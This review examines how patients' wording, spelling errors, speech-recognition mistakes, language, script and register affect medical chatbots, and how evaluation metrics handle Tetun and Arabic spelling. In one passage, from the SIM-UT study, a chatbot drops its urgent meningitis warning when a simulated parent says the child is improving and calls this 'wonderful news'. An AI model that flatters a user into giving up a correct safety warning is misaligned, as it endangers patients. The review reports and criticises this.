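Models can give different answers to the same question, so part of any inconsistency has nothing to do with the patient's wording. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about treatments along with the relevant trial abstracts. When a model answered an identical question twice, its two conclusions about the evidence agreed 76.2% of the time. When one version asked whether the treatment worked and the other whether it did not, agreement fell to 72.0%. The framing did have an effect, but most of the disagreement also occurred when the questions were identical. Reporting only the 72.0% would have wrongly attributed all of the disagreement to wording.

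The models' conclusions were no less stable with plain wording than with technical wording. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Every model received the same abstracts however the question was worded, whereas a real chatbot often has to search for sources using the patient's own words. The plain questions were also short and correctly spelled, and some left out information. For a rare cancer of the womb, "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" became "treatment after surgery", which could also refer to many other treatments.

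Clinicians also respond to how a patient talks. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared them with models on cases where the patient's gender or style of language changed but the clinical content did not. The models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did.

### Misspelled and missing words

Spelling mistakes often do little harm. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, an older medical model that can't hold a conversation, on text with typing errors, words replaced by others that sound alike, or missing words. In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by more than half in 15, and 12 of those involved GPT. Missing words reduced performance most, which fits with the Oxford trial, where participants who left out a symptom got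 worse advice.

Those results do not transfer easily to patients' questions, because a program made the errors in tweets, medical abstracts and questions about clinical notes. Some of the improvements would also not help a patient. For example, the dataset labelled an abstract about gallbladder cancer "digestive system disease", so the model's original answer, a tumour, counted as wrong. After the program garbled words like "cancer", the model chose the digestive label and its score went up.

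Results were less reassuring for questions closer to what a health worker would ask. In *Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots*, Kumar, Reddy and Reddy (2025) tested a chatbot from the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Delhi, meant for India's community health workers. It looks up answers in government training manuals and declines to answer if it finds nothing. The researchers made more than 48,000 altered versions of 509 English questions, with typing errors, split words, sound-alike spellings or new phrasing. They ran the chatbot with five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B.

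Non-answers rose by 12 to 17% on average, depending on the model, even though the manuals contained the answers. Sound-alike spellings led to the largest increases, 22 to 27%, compared with 1 to 8% for rephrased questions. This matters for patients with low literacy, who are likely to spell unfamiliar words by sound. The averages include questions in which the program changed nearly every word, so one or two mistakes would have a smaller effect.

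The answers looked much more robust than this because Kumar and colleagues scored similarity only when the chatbot gave an answer. GPT-4o-mini had the best similarity score, 0.86 out of 1, and the largest rise in non-answers. If a chatbot declined 30 of 100 misspelled questions and scored 0.86 on the other 70, counting non-answers as zero would lower its score to 0.60. Zero may be too harsh, since declining is often right when a medical question is unclear, but the more questions a chatbot declines, the more excluding them overstates its performance. The chatbot's standard reply also asks users to rephrase, which is hard for someone who has already spelled the word as well as she can.

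### Spoken questions

Voice messages avoid spelling, but speech-recognition software makes its own mistakes, which tend to affect important words. Kumar and colleagues also collected 1,026 recordings of health workers asking questions in Hindi. The software turned "colostrum", the first breast milk, into "chlorostem", and "asphyxia" into "X physia". Non-answers rose by 4 to 8%.

Some errors produce a real word, which makes them harder to notice. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, describe a WhatsApp chatbot running GPT-4 that 20 community health workers in Rajasthan used between May and August 2024. One of them asked by voice about a baby's slow breathing. The software transcribed *saans* ("breath") as *saas* ("mother-in-law"), so the question no longer mentioned breathing. ASHABot replied that this was probably a translation error and answered the question about breathing.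 The researchers attribute this to its receiving the question in both Hindi and English.

The nonsense probably helped too, because when a mistake produces a sensible question, nothing in the text shows that it's wrong. The software also changed BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, to "BCC". The chatbot passed questions it couldn't answer to nurse-midwives, and the one who received this question ignored it because she assumed that BCC was a vaccine she didn't know. When *vajan* (weight) became *bhajan* (a devotional song), the nurse-midwives listened to the original recording and answered correctly. Some health workers stopped using voice for critical questions. One preferred to ask her supervisor which vaccine to give, in case the chatbot misheard her.

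Developers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate:

- Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Word error rate treats all words as equally important. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". One word in five is wrong, so the error rate is 20%. If a patient says "er, well, there is some extra bleeding" and the software drops the first two words, the error rate is 29% but the meaning is unchanged. In the same study, two clinicians judged 298 misheard statements by patients in English consultations, and their ratings of clinical impact correlated poorly with word error rate. Errors can affect even one-word replies. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), the developers of a telephone assistant report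 that software can mistake the Spanish *sí* ("yes") for the letter C, which could corrupt a patient's confirmation.

The error rate is still useful for finding languages in which speech recognition hardly works. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026), Google's software had an error rate of 16.2% in Hindi, 33.2% in Telugu and 70.7% in Odia. Those recordings were about farming, and medical vocabulary could be harder or easier to recognise. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations using note-taking software in Indian consultations had each built their own private tests, so a hospital cannot compare their results.

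A high word error rate can also overstate the damage. Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*, tested speech recognition software on recordings about sexual and reproductive health in three Ghanaian languages. The models built for each language got 56 to 64% of words wrong but only 19 to 21% of characters, so many of the wrong words may have been off by a letter or two. A language model or a reader can often correct such errors, unless the wrong letter produces a different word, as with breath and mother-in-law. In a separate trial of a voice app that used different speech software, users gave a thumbs-up to all 26 of the health answers they rated. This suggests the app is usable but, like the clarity ratings in Mannheim, isn't evidence that the answers were right.

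The most direct safeguard against mishearing is to let the user check what the chatbot heard. When ASHABot could not answer a voice message, it sent back its transcript so the user could spot the mistake and try again. It did not send the transcript when it had an answer, which is when a plausible mishearing is most dangerous. A patient who cannot read would need to hear the question read back. Because *saas* and *saans* sound so alike, the chatbot would do better to rephrase the question and ask, "Is your baby having trouble breathing?"

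## The language, script and register of the reply

A chatbot can interpret a patient's question correctly and still reply in words or a script she doesn't know. Few evaluations score this, partly because it isn't obvious whether the reply should sound like the patient, her doctor, or neither.

### Scoring how well an answer fits its question

In *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*, Rahman and Lybarger (2025) scored register by how well the answer fitted the question, using a method called Style Perturbed Question Answering (SPQA). They took 350 health questions from Reddit, each with an expert's answer, and had GPT-4o rewrite every question in eight styles: four reading levels from elementary to graduate school, plus formal, informal, layperson and medical expert. Ten open models answered the originals and the rewrites. GPT-4o then scored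 each answer on correctness, completeness, coherence and fluency, and a new criterion, linguistic adaptability.

GPT-4o scored adaptability, or how well an answer adopted the question's style and tone, as 0, 1 or 2. Under the scoring instructions, an answer that earns 0 doesn't match the question and would be unreadable for the person who asked it, while one that earns 2 is appropriate and easy for that person to read. The instructions don't make clear how to score an answer that matches the question but isn't readable, or one that is readable but doesn't match. Suppose a woman copies a term from her hospital letter and asks, "What is the prognosis in HFrEF?" (a form of heart failure). A plain answer wouldn't match her wording, and she wouldn't understand a technical answer that did.

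These are the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the change in adaptability for four of the eight styles:

| Model | Correctness, original questions | Adaptability, original questions | Elementary | Informal | Graduate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 0.62 | 0.63 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 0.61 | 0.64 | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
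| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.68 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.57 | 0.67 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Phi-4 | 0.56 | 0.66 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.59 | 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.62 | 0.65 | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
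| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.64 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Every model lost the most adaptability on graduate or expert wording. Rahman and Lybarger treat this as a failure to adapt, but a chatbot that answered everyone in the same fairly plain language could produce the same result, and that would be good for most patients. The drop for elementary wording matters more for patients with low literacy, because it suggests that the answers did not become simple enough to match the simpler questions. Informal wording made almost no difference, probably because questions on Reddit are already informal.

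Adaptability also doesn't predict correctness. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest adaptability score but tied for the lowest correctness score. The correctness scores are odd, since Qwen3 0.6B scored higher than Llama 3 70B, a model more than a hundred times its size. Some of the losses may also come from content missing from the rewritten questions. In the paper's example, rewriting a question at elementary level cut it from 364 words to 96, but GPT-4o still compared the answer with an expert's reply to the full question.

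Three medical students scored a sample of answers using the same instructions. Their scores correlated at 0.47 with one another and at 0.36 with GPT-4o's. Rahman and Lybarger don't report agreement on adaptability alone, but combining two qualities in one criterion would tend to lower agreement.

### Verity and Max

Patients may not want a chatbot that sounds like them. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) describes a July 2024 study in which researchers asked staff at a large institution in Bangalore, India, which of two chatbots' advice they would accept. The 100 participants in the first phase held jobs ranging from research to kitchen work, and half had no education beyond grade 12. They compared pairs of WhatsApp conversations that the researchers had written with two doctors, so the study did not test a live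 model. A researcher read the conversations aloud to anyone who was uncomfortable reading.

Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis. One, which the paper calls Verity, recommended the treatment in clinical guidelines, while the other, Max, recommended what many Indian patients are used to getting. A third chatbot, Clarity, appeared only in the second phase and gave Verity's advice with a short explanation. Participants never saw the names.

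| Patient | Verity | Max | Clarity's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 with a cold | Paracetamol for fever over 100°F, steam, rest, fluids | Antibiotics for five days, steam, rest, fluids | Antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds |
| Child of 18 months with watery diarrhoea | Rehydration solution and zinc | Rehydration solution and an antidiarrhoeal drug | The drug works fast but is not recommended under age two |
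| Woman of 20 with tension headaches | Painkillers by mouth if pain is severe, food, sleep | A paracetamol injection, food, sleep | Injections are only for acute cases |

In the first phase, 54% of participants chose Max for at least two of the three patients. That is not a statistically significant majority, although the paper's abstract says most users rejected the correct advice. In the less educated group, 72% preferred Max, compared with 36% of those with a degree.

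Many participants expected a consultation to end in a prescription. One called Verity "too passive", and another said people can rest without being told to. Many also took directive language as a sign of competence. One found Verity less believable because it offered the patient options, "unlike a typical Indian doctor". Another thought Max sounded like a doctor because it gave "a big medicine name".

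Participants also called Max smarter, more human and more empathetic, though the conversations were equivalent apart from the treatment. The researchers swapped the small differences in dialogue between the two chatbots from participant to participant. One person knew that zinc was right for diarrhoea and still chose Max because it "seems smarter". People evidently judged each chatbot's manner partly by its advice. An evaluation that asks patients how competent or caring a chatbot sounds will therefore partly measure whether it prescribed what they expected.

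In the second phase, another 100 people compared Max with Clarity, and 85% preferred Clarity. Some still preferred Max for being "short and crisp". The result is encouraging because Clarity's explanations took only a sentence or two. But the explanations add content, so the result doesn't show what a change of wording alone would do. The participants were also imagining an illness, and a parent up at night with a sick child may have less patience for explanations.

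### Should a framework reward the manner patients trust?

The argument for rewarding it is that advice can only help patients who accept it. One participant said that after talking to Verity they would need another doctor "for some real treatment". That doctor might well prescribe the antibiotics.

However, a manner that patients trust can also make bad advice persuasive. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients to test three WhatsApp health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, running on versions of ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, Google's medical model. In one South African conversation, a child with an ear infection had possible signs of meningitis, and the chatbot at first correctly treated this as urgent. When the simulated parent suggested that the child was getting better, the chatbot agreed that the infection might be clearing up, "which is wonderful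 news". The reply is plain and warm and matches the parent's hopeful tone, so a judge scoring only how well its register fits her message could give it full marks.

Evaluators can avoid this by scoring wording only in answers whose content has already passed. Correct advice can be as direct as Max's. Here is Verity's advice for a cold, with a warning about antibiotics, in a hesitant version:

> You probably don't need antibiotics for a cold. You could try resting and drinking more, and paracetamol might be an option if your fever is over 100°F.

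A directive version keeps the same content:

> Do not take antibiotics for a cold. Rest and drink more. If your fever is over 100°F, take paracetamol.

Raghunath and colleagues varied the treatment and the explanation but not how directive the advice was, so their study can't show how much a directive manner helps. Testing that would take four versions of each answer, with correct and incorrect advice each written in a hesitant and a directive form. If the directive form made people more willing to accept both kinds of advice, as seems likely, it would deserve credit only when the advice is correct.

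### Five ways to write one sentence

Before an evaluator can judge manner, the reply has to be in a language and script that the patient can read. Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, built a WhatsApp chatbot on GPT-4o to answer questions about menstrual health from women at public colleges in Lahore, Pakistan. They list five ways in which such a student might write one sentence:

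| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| English | This task is easy. I will finish it today. |
| Urdu in Latin letters | Yeh kaam asaan hai. Main aaj issay khatam karoon gi. |
| The same, with an English word | Yeh kaam easy hai. Main aaj issay khatam karun gi. |
| One sentence in each language | This task is easy. Main aaj issay khatam karoon gi. |
| Urdu in its own script | یہ کام آسان ہے۔ میں آج اسے ختم کروں گی۔ |

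Thirty students took part in workshops before the chatbot launched. They spoke mostly Urdu, but all of them avoided Urdu script in messages because Latin letters were easier to type. Thirteen women then used the chatbot for two weeks. Five wrote in romanised Urdu, five mixed Urdu and English, and three used only English.

Prompts alone often failed to keep the chatbot's replies in a consistent language, so the researchers trained a small classifier to label each message as English or Urdu. This reduced abrupt switches between languages. But two labels can't distinguish five forms, and neither label fits a message with one sentence in each language.

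Urdu verbs can also show the speaker's gender, a feature of register that an English rubric would miss. The chatbot used feminine forms for itself, though nobody had instructed it to. One woman had hesitated to ask personal questions until she saw a feminine verb, concluded that the chatbot was female and felt comfortable enough to ask. That is valuable, but the verb form was not evidence that the answers were right.

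### Should the reply mirror the patient?

Replying in the script the patient used is a sensible default. *Script Gap* found that most of the Hindi messages to one Indian service were in Latin letters. Answering them all in Devanagari would ignore the service's best clue about what each person can read. The clue is imperfect because people often choose a script for its keyboard. The Lahore students could presumably read Urdu script well, and a mother who reads only Devanagari may have a son who types for her in Latin letters. The chatbot could ask patients once which script they prefer, showing a short example of each, and also offer a voice message.

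The language of the latest message is also only a rough guide to which language the reply should use. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole. In two short chatbot conversations, the students changed language between messages but rarely within one. English dominated, but Spanish and the Creole made up 15% of messages about university life and 24% of messages about local food and culture. A chatbot that fixes its language after the first message would often reply in the wrong one. But Bush and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people avoided languages that they didn't expect a system to handle. If a patient writes in poor English for that reason, a chatbot that mirrors her will reply in English, and she may never learn that it can reply in her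 own language.

Copying how a patient mixes languages is riskier. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed predictable mixing, but when it was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork", they enjoyed the task less and did worse at it. Mixing can also make a reply more natural. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), annotators found mixed Hindi and English more natural in Latin letters because people usually write it that way in informal messages. A cautious chatbot would reply in the patient's main language and script, and use an English word only if the patient has used it or it is the usual word.

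A reply that uses a patient's words should not also adopt her beliefs. During the Lahore workshops, someone asked ChatGPT whether "filthy blood" stays inside the body after a period. One reply advised seeing a doctor if it did, which treated a myth as a medical problem. The researchers' own chatbot made the opposite mistake when a woman asked whether her bleeding had increased because dental medicine is "warm". Many Pakistanis believe that certain foods and medicines are "warm", meaning that they heat the body, but the chatbot interpreted the word as temperature and replied that medicines are not warm. A better reply would acknowledge what she meant, say that this is not the cause, and explain which medicines can increase bleeding.

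### Which English words are harmful?

A rule against all foreign words would penalise perfectly good answers, since patients in many countries say "HIV". The HealMed Research Team (2026), in *HealMed*, wrote a more careful rule for a benchmark of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, marks an answer "yes" for a language problem in any of three cases:

- it is mainly in the wrong language
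- it mixes languages in a way that interferes with comprehension
- it leaves something untranslated that should have been in the target language

Customary terms such as CT, MRI and HIV don't count as problems, nor does an English name in brackets after the local one. The judge can answer "maybe", which counts as half a problem.

By this rule, an average of 17.0% of answers in Swahili and 30.9% of those in Zulu had a problem across ten models, which ranged from GPT-5.4 to the small medical model MediPhi. These rates are separate from the overall score, which averages five medical ratings. Keeping them separate makes it easy to see what went wrong, but anyone who looks only at the overall score could miss that a Zulu speaker got her answer in English.

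The rule fails to specify whose comprehension counts. The clinicians the HealMed team consulted described their own profession's customs. A Japanese clinician generally preferred Japanese terms but kept English for many tests and scans. A Thai clinician kept much more English, because many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation and spelling them out in Thai letters can make them harder to recognise. These are good reasons to keep English terms in a note to another doctor, but a patient who reads only Thai script may not be able to sound out "MRI", and even a good reader of English may not know that "MS" means multiple sclerosis. For patients, evaluators should base the list of accepted terms on what patients say, with a separate list for each language.

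### Length and Hinglish on WhatsApp

Replies in messaging apps also need to be fairly short. Mittal and colleagues capped replies at 600 characters to suit a phone screen, and the Lahore chatbot had a limit of 120 words, the length of the longest answer a gynaecologist wrote for it. Answer D to the mother's question, the plain reply with every danger sign, has 114 words and about 550 characters, so it just fits both limits. Answer B, which leaves out the danger signs, has about 260 characters. Either limit therefore leaves room for a complete answer, but a chatbot that opens with two sentences of sympathy may have to drop a warning to fit.

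MedGemma tended to write long, structured replies with bullet points, and it needed more prompting than ChatGPT even after the researchers set the length cap. In the South African chatbot, the share of test conversations that passed on communication quality rose from 26% to 95% with MedGemma and from 42% to 97% with ChatGPT over three rounds of changes. The criterion covered plain language and message length and encouraged emoticons. Mittal and colleagues added scenarios between rounds and revised the chatbots in response to the same judge's verdicts, so the final scores are weak evidence of how real parents and teachers would find the messages.

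The Indian chatbot screened people for a breathing rehabilitation programme. Many users typed in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English written in Latin letters, even though the interface was in Devanagari. With MedGemma, the chatbot sorted the English conversations correctly but consistently missed details in Hindi and Hinglish that could decide whether the programme was safe for someone, such as *sirf ek hafte se* ("only for a week") and a doctor's advice to rest. A fluent Hinglish reply would have hidden the mistake, because people assume that someone who talks like them has understood them.

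Everyday words can also be too vague to repeat. *Jee ghabrana* literally means nausea, but people also use it for feeling unwell in general. Repeating the phrase would sound natural but leave the symptom unclear, so the chatbot should ask whether the patient feels like vomiting.

### A register criterion for two raters

Two raters are more likely to agree if they answer narrow questions about a named reader than if they judge whether a reply has the right tone. Before they see any replies, the evaluator should write down who the reader is, which language and script she has chosen, and which English terms are acceptable. The evaluator also needs a list of everyday words for the symptoms, medicines and actions involved, checked with a few patients. The raters then mark each reply pass or fail on four items:

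| Item | A reply passes if | Example of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Language and script | All of it is in the language and script she chose, or those of her latest message if she hasn't chosen, apart from the accepted terms | An answer in Devanagari to someone who asked for Latin letters |
| Words | It names every symptom, medicine and action with a word from the list, or explains the term at first use | "Low-osmolarity" with no explanation |
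| Instructions | It tells the reader herself what to do, and offers options only where more than one is safe | "The caregiver must give the child ORS" |
| Urgency | For every danger sign, it says where to go and how soon | "You may want to see a doctor" |

Answer C, written in the register of a government notice, fails the instructions item because it addresses "the caregiver", and the urgency item because it omits how soon to go. Answers B and D pass both items, even though B mentions no danger signs. Raters should therefore apply these items only after someone has checked that the answer contains the essential content.

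The items leave out warmth and trustworthiness because people in Bangalore found the chatbot that prescribed what they expected both warm and trustworthy. To test the items, two raters, at least one from the patients' community, could each mark the same 50 replies independently. If they disagree on more than five replies for any item, the evaluator should rewrite that item and test it on 50 new replies.

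## Spelling in Tetun and dialectal Arabic

A reply in the right language and script can still spell a word in a way its reader doesn't recognise, especially where spelling is unsettled. Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste, got an official orthography only in 2004, by government decree, and linguists at the Dili Institute of Technology have developed a rival standard. The word for "which" is *ne'ebé* in the official spelling and *neebe* in the rival one. De Jesus and Nunes (2024), in *Establishing a Foundation for Tetun Ad-hoc Text Retrieval*, also found *nebe* and *neebé* in a collection of 33,550 Tetun documents, mostly news articles.

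Medical terms add to the difficulty because Tetun borrows heavily from Portuguese and respells the words it borrows. *Cerveja* (beer) becomes *serveja*, and *rápido* (fast) becomes *rápidu*. A writer who knows both languages can easily mix the two spelling systems.

### Translating medical answers into Tetun

Health makes up 28% of the questions people ask Labadain Chat, a general chatbot for Tetun speakers, but little medical text exists in Tetun for training or testing a model. In *Labadain-MedQA*, De Jesus and Nunes (2026) therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, to translate 39,077 English medical question-and-answer pairs into Tetun.

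The model processed each text in two calls. It first translated the text, using ten sample translations as a guide. It then revised the spelling, using the official rules for adapting Portuguese words and a list of Tetun words that models often get wrong. Keeping the steps separate is sensible because a developer can see which spellings changed and check that nothing else did. But De Jesus and Nunes did not compare the texts before and after the revision, so we can't tell how much it helped.

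They did compare the final translations with human ones. A professional translator worked from the same English originals for 50 of the pairs. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals then rated both sets from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which:

| | Human | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 4.53 | 4.18 |
| Tetun fluency | 4.33 | 3.86 |

The machine translations were good but clearly worse, especially in fluency. Gemini was given a correct English answer to translate, a task that didn't require medical knowledge or interpreting what a patient meant, so a chatbot replying directly to patients in Tetun could easily be less accurate. The raters judged whether the Tetun was natural, clear and understandable but did not score spelling separately, so a misspelled drug name may or may not have affected their ratings.

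De Jesus and Nunes also trained several models on the translations. The best, Gemma 4 12B, improved from 55.2% to 60.9% on US medical exam questions translated into Tetun. This is encouraging, but the questions were multiple-choice, so the test didn't measure whether the model spells well or learned misspellings from its training data.

### What BLEU, chrF++ and ROUGE-L count

Human raters are scarce in a language like Tetun, so researchers also score translations automatically against a reference. De Jesus and Nunes used three measures of overlap, each running from 0 to 100:

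- BLEU counts how many of the translation's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the score if the translation is too short.
- chrF++ counts short runs of characters as well as single words and word pairs, so a nearly identical spelling still earns some credit.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.

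Each score was calculated twice, the second time after orthographic normalisation, which replaced hyphens with spaces and removed apostrophes and accents from both texts.

| Measure | Original spelling | Normalised spelling |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 23.45 | 26.68 |
| chrF++ | 55.17 | 57.53 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.78 | 61.30 |

All three scores rose, although no medical fact in any translation had changed. BLEU rose by 14% and the others by about 4%, because BLEU counts matching runs of words and a single respelled word breaks every run that contains it.

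A sentence from the dataset shows how this works. In English it reads "Low estradiol production leads to genitourinary syndrome of menopause". (Estradiol is a form of oestrogen.) Here is the Tetun, without a synonym that follows in brackets:

> Produsaun estradiól ne'ebé tun lori ba sindroma jenitourináriu menopauza nian.

We can compare this reference text with two altered versions. The first drops every accent and apostrophe, which turns three words into *estradiol*, *neebe* and *jenitourinariu*. The second keeps the official spelling but replaces *tun* ("low") with *aas* ("high"), which reverses the medical claim.

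| Version | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accents or apostrophes | 7 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 32.5 | 70 |
| "High" instead of "low" | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 7 | 65.8 | 90 |

The false sentence gets twice the BLEU score of the harmless one. Normalisation corrects the order by raising the harmless sentence to 100, but the false one still scores 65.8, far above the average for the real translations. Normalisation also removes only the differences it was built to remove. It turns *ne'ebé* and *neebé* into *neebe*, but leaves *nebe* as a different word.

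Normalised BLEU was still only 26.68, so accents, apostrophes and hyphens explain only a small part of the mismatch between Gemini and the human translator. Most of the rest is probably different wording, some of it good. The gain from normalising doesn't show that Gemini misspelled anything, since the human translator may have departed from the official spelling.

The problem in the example is common in languages without settled spelling. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, tested several measures on two Swiss German dialects. They took pairs of translations that native speakers had rated as perfect but that differed in spelling, and wrote a third version with a changed meaning. In one case, staff "treated for injuries" became staff "punished because of injuries". A measure passed if it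 scored the two good translations closer to each other than to the false one. BLEU passed in 14% of cases for the Bern dialect and 19% for Zurich, and chrF++ in 12% and 15%. COMET-22, a neural measure trained on human ratings, passed in only 24% and 31%. Aepli and colleagues put the success rate of random guessing at 50%.

### Scores that compare meaning

COMET and BERTScore are among the measures designed to compare meaning instead of exact words. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers, then matches each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference. "Take medicine two times each day" and "Take medication twice daily" mean nearly the same thing but share only the word "take", so BLEU gives them a low similarity score, but BERTScore can give them a high one.

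BERTScore can in principle tolerate unusual spellings too, if its language model was trained on enough of them. That is doubtful for Tetun, which had fewer than 45,000 web documents in 2023. Aepli and colleagues improved their own measures by training them further on Swiss German text, but the measures still passed in at most about a third of cases.

BERTScore's greater weakness is that it can miss a small change in wording that matters medically. If a chatbot advises 50 mg of zinc instead of 5 mg, every other word in the sentence still matches. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from radiology, in which one report describes a 3-cm lung mass and another an 8-cm mass. They count this as a clinically significant error, whereas reporting a breathing tube as 0.9 cm from the fork of the windpipe instead of 1 cm is harmless. A useful score should fall sharply for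 the lung mass error, hardly move for the breathing tube error, and keep falling as errors get worse. They found that existing measures often fail to separate serious errors from trivial ones.

*MedMeta* (2026) had seven models write the conclusions of medical reviews from study abstracts. It then reversed the factual claims in the abstracts and ran the models again, which produced false conclusions. The sound conclusions scored 0.835 to 0.855 out of 1 on BERTScore, and the false ones scored 0.840 to 0.845. For five of the seven models, the false conclusions scored slightly higher. A panel of model judges with a detailed rubric gave the sound conclusions 2.55 to 3.16 out of 5 and the false ones about 1.

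Those texts were in English, but BERTScore does little better with live chatbot replies in Telugu, an Indian language. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses*, Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity questions about pregnancy in English and Telugu, and had them answer in Telugu. They used BERTScore to compare the replies with a gynaecologist's answers, and ten gynaecologists rated the replies for accuracy from 1 to 10.

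| Chatbot and language of the question | BERTScore | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, English | 0.704 | 8.0 |
| Perplexity, Telugu | 0.703 | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Telugu | 0.702 | 8.0 |
| Gemini, English | 0.693 | 10.0 |
| Gemini, Telugu | 0.690 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o, English | 0.684 | 7.0 |

BERTScore correctly identified the least accurate set of replies, but it ranked the two most accurate sets fourth and fifth. The BERTScores span only 0.02, while the accuracy ratings run from 7 to a perfect 10. Bhanusree and colleagues don't report how many questions they asked, so the exact order may not mean much. Still, a developer who chose by BERTScore would not have chosen the chatbot that the gynaecologists preferred.

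### Can leftover English inflate a score?

A translation can also get a high similarity score by leaving words untranslated. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) checked for this. Four models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, translated 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and back into English, and the researchers compared the results with the originals using LaBSE, another meaning-based score. Tagalog, a language of the Philippines with relatively little text online, scored 0.950, close to Spanish at 0.954.

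The Tagalog translations kept 68.2% of the English medical terms, compared with 21.2% for the Spanish ones. A term left in English can come back unchanged when the text is translated back, which might make the translation look more faithful than it is. Anyaegbuna and colleagues therefore tested whether translations that kept more English terms scored higher. For Tagalog and Haitian Creole combined, the correlation was practically zero (+0.018), and they concluded that leftover English had not inflated the results.

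That average combines correlations in opposite directions. For Haitian Creole, the correlation was −0.380, so translations with more English tended to score lower. For Tagalog, where the concern about inflated scores is greatest, it was +0.189, which is positive but not statistically significant. A stronger test would replace the English terms in the same Tagalog translations with Tagalog ones and score them again. Even if that test found no inflation, it would not show whether patients understand the English terms. Anyaegbuna and colleagues also warn that scores of this kind may miss an invented dose or "do not take" mistranslated as "take".

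### Arabic dialects and the CODA convention

Tetun has an official spelling to check against. Modern Standard Arabic does too, but it is nobody's native language, and the dialects people speak and use in messages have no official spelling. Writers can spell a dialect word as it sounds or according to its origin. For example, "heart" is *qalb* in standard Arabic, but people in Beirut pronounce the first consonant as a catch in the throat. *The Arabic Generality Score* (Shaban and Habash, 2025) explains that a writer from Beirut may spell it either way, and that some dialect words have more than 25 spellings. An unusual spelling may simply reflect how the writer speaks, as with romanised Hindi.

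Researchers created the Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic (CODA) so that software could treat such variants as one word. It keeps a dialect's own vocabulary and grammar but usually spells words by their origin, which brings them closer to standard Arabic. These examples are from Beirut. The first three come from a sentence in Alhafni, Al-Towaity and colleagues (2024), *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization*:

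| Meaning | As written | In CODA |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | أهوة | قهوة |
| two | تنان | اثنين |
| if | إزا | اذا |
| heart | ألب | قلب |

An evaluator could convert both a chatbot's reply and the reference answer to CODA before comparing them. This should work for everyday words, but CODA is less reliable for foreign ones. In the collection that Alhafni and colleagues used, annotators applying CODA spelled "hamburger" in more than one way because the Arabic letters don't clearly show its pronunciation. Many medicine names are also foreign words, so CODA may be least reliable for the words that patients most need spelled consistently.

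Simpler normalisation merges a few letters that people often interchange. Alkhder, Pasa and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026*, used it to evaluate their entry in a competition to translate English dialogues into the Arabic of 13 countries. Their rules included removing vowel marks and merging different forms of the letter alef. They scored the translations with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces. Normalising both the translations and the references raised the average score from 20.80 to 22.36. The gain was 2.68 points for Saudi Arabic but only 0.64 for Moroccan.

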